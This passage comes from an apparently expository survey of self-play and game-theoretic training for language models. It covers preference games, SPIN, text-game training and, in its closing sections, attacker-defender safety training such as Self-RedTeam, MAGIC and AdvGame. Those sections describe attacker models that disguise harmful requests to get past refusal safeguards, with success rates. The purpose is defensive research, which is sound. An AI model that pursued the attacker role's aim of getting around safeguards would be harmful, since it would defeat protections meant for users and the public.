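With suitable step sizes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted equilibrium and the latest model is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ after $T$ updates. For $\tau = 0.1$, this bound falls below 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. Language models do not meet the proof's assumption that the model is a table with one probability per answer.

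For real models, Munos and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The model writes one answer, an opponent writes another, and a preference model trained on human comparisons supplies the reward. They trained models to summarise text and asked a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the results:

| Opponent during training | How often the judge preferred the result to the RLHF model's |
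|---|---|
| Only the starting model | 15% |
| Only the latest version | 49% |
| Blend with weight 1/8 on the starting model | 60% |
| Blend with weight 1/4 on the starting model | 52% |
| Blend with weight 3/8 on the starting model | 56% |
| Moving average of past weights, faster or slower | 47% or 32% |

The variant closest to fictitious play uses a moving average of the network's weights. The judge preferred the averaged network to the latest one 66% of the time with the slower average, but only 48% with the faster one. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods separately, and they warn against concluding that one approach is better. The model with weight 1/8 beat all 13 others in the comparison, but this does not measure its exploitability, because none of the others had trained to beat it.

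In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) showed that a single no-regret player can approximate an equilibrium of a preference game by playing against itself. The average strategies of two no-regret players approach an equilibrium. In a preference game, both players have the same options and mirrored payoffs. If they start alike and update alike, they remain identical, so one copy is enough. If its total regret after $T$ rounds is $R_T$, its average strategy is within $2R_T/T$ of an equilibrium.

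Self-play preference optimisation (SPO) samples several behaviours from the current policy and gives each a reward equal to the share of the others it beats. The experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models. When the preferences were circular, SPO consistently found the equilibrium mixture, while the reward-model method always settled on a single behaviour.

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), a method for language models by Yue Wu and colleagues, uses the exponential weights rule to raise the probability of answers that beat the current model's own in each round. Its guarantee of convergence to an equilibrium covers the average of all the models, but developers usually keep only the latest one. If preferences are circular, the latest model can circle the equilibrium forever, as exponential weights does in rock-paper-scissors.

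### SPIN and other uses of the name

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) starts from prompts with answers written by people. According to *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes software for this kind of training, a frozen copy of the model also answers each prompt, and the model trains to prefer the human answer. The newly trained model then replaces the frozen copy for the next round.

SPIN always counts the human answer as the winner, so it never tests whether the new model's answers are better than the old one's. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses SPIN as imitation learning with two players. One learns to tell human answers from generated ones, and the other learns to write answers that pass as human. Learning ends once the two kinds of answer are indistinguishable, so the human data sets the target. Developers keep the last model, and the method does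 not try to reduce exploitability against rival answers.

SPIN can still be useful. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), one round of SPIN matched direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a reward model, even though DPO used 62,000 new examples. A second round beat DPO on most tests. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) proposes a more stable version of SPIN.

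"Self-play" also refers to training in which a model writes its own exercises. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model acts as both a challenger that writes queries and a solver that answers them, so the supply of human-written queries does not limit training.

### Playing text games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on text versions of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. All three are two-player games, made zero-sum by scoring a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. One network played both sides, always with its latest weights. The goal was to improve the models' general reasoning, not to approximate an equilibrium.

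The method makes the winner's moves more likely, but one seat can have an advantage. In Kuhn poker, the first player loses slightly on average even when both play perfectly. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore subtract the average result for each game and seat from the reward. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning within about 100 updates.

After training, they gave the models eight reasoning tests, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. As a control, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. These are average scores:

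| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4. The gains were large for the three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and only one or two points for the others. Part of the benefit may therefore be that base models learn to write out their reasoning before answering, which other kinds of training also teach.

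Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Training against a random opponent made reasoning collapse. Training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped at first and then levelled off, while the win rate against it rose from 0% to 62.5%. The self-play model won about 51% of its games against the version of itself from 16 updates earlier, which the researchers interpret as a steadily adapting challenge. But a player that cycles through the same strategies would also win about half its games against a recent version of itself. Self-play's larger gains on the reasoning tests are better evidence that it helped.

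*SPIRAL* measures playing strength by win rates, not exploitability, although Kuhn poker is small enough that the model's exploitability could be computed exactly from how often it takes each action. For a larger game, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents to exploit fixed versions of Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by regularised Nash dynamics. In a small three-player version, the opponents' winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced versions of Solly, which is only a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win.

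*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) is closer to Brown's method. Its players write their strategies as text. A language model condenses all of an opponent's past strategies into one, and the other player looks for a best response to this summary. The summary stands in for an equal mixture of the past strategies but can differ from it. If half of the past strategies always open with a high bid and half with a low one, the mixture opens high half the time. A summary that recommends a bid in between would describe a strategy the opponent never used, and the best response to it might not be a best response to the mixture. The instructions forbid inventing tactics, which makes this less likely.

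### Attackers against defenders

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They usually collect prompts that get past the model's safeguards, train the model to resist them and repeat the process, which is close to iterated best response. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train the attacker and defender together, using a method called Self-RedTeam. One model first plays the attacker, who rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and then the defender, who answers it. A separate classifier judges whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The defender is rewarded for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker is rewarded when the defender fails.

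Liu, Jiang and colleagues proved that at a Nash equilibrium of an idealised version of this game, where an unsafe answer earns the defender −1 and a safe one at least 0, the defender answers every prompt safely. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, an attacker could hold the defender to −1 by always sending that prompt. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the defender would earn at most −1. But the defender could earn at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

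The proof assumes the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt. If the defender randomises, the proof shows only that its average reward for each prompt is not negative, and a defender could achieve that by giving an unsafe answer a third of the time and a very good one otherwise. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by requiring the defender to reply as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender gives must then score at least as well as a refusal, so it is safe. This result depends only on the requirement on the defender, but the attacker matters in practice because it finds prompts for the defender to train on.

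Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means whatever the classifier accepts. The games used in training are also not exactly zero-sum. In Self-RedTeam, both roles earn bonuses for using the right format, and the attacker earns one for keeping the original intent. Liu, Jiang and colleagues treat these bonuses as limits on the allowed strategies.

In tests on Qwen2.5-14B, self-play training cut the success rate of one set of disguised harmful requests from 74% to 37%. Training only the defender, on a fixed set of prompts, cut it to 51%. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. The self-play model was still far from the theoretical guarantee. An attacking program that could spread its attempts over several turns of conversation succeeded on 66% of requests, down from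 76%.

MAGIC uses separate attacker and defender models and freezes one while the other trains. With Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the success rate of one set of disguised requests from 36.5% to 2.3%, compared with 25.5% for Self-RedTeam. The control experiments gave mixed evidence for training both sides. On another set, disguised requests succeeded 12.7% of the time against a defender trained with a frozen attacker and 19.8% against the full method. But the full method answered 94.5% of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 81.2% for the defender trained with a frozen attacker.

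Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the game between attacker and defender should not be zero-sum. An attacker who gains whenever the defender does badly can win by making the defender write gibberish, which teaches it little about safety. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker gains when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They show that this game has a unique equilibrium, but their argument lets the defender's reply depend on the original request, which a real defender cannot see. If an attacker could turn a harmful and a harmless request into the same prompt, the defender's best reply would depend on how often each request produced that prompt, just as the best reply to a bet in poker depends on how often it is a bluff.

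AdvGame generates its training conversations with moving averages of the two models' weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, Paulus and colleagues measured how often two sets of disguised requests succeeded after they removed one component at a time:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores answers singly instead of comparing them | 14.1% | 30.8% |
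| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% |

Removing the moving average hurt performance the most. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without it the models overfit to each other's latest changes, the problem that averaging solves in fictitious play. Results also varied between models. The Llama version answered only 70% of harmless requests worded to look harmful, down from 99%.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) trains one model as both attacker and defender, with rewards that always add up to the same total. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses separate models and trains the attacker on its own first, to keep the defender from dominating.

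Most of this work comes closest to measuring exploitability when it runs automated attacks that adapt to the finished model. Paulus and colleagues tried three such attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacks' success rates fell from 45–62% to 7–25% after training. Stronger attacks might do better, as the adversaries trained against KataGo did. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) measures exploitability more directly. It builds populations of attackers and defenders with policy-space response oracles and reports NashConv, the sum of both sides' possible gains, though its best responses also come from training.
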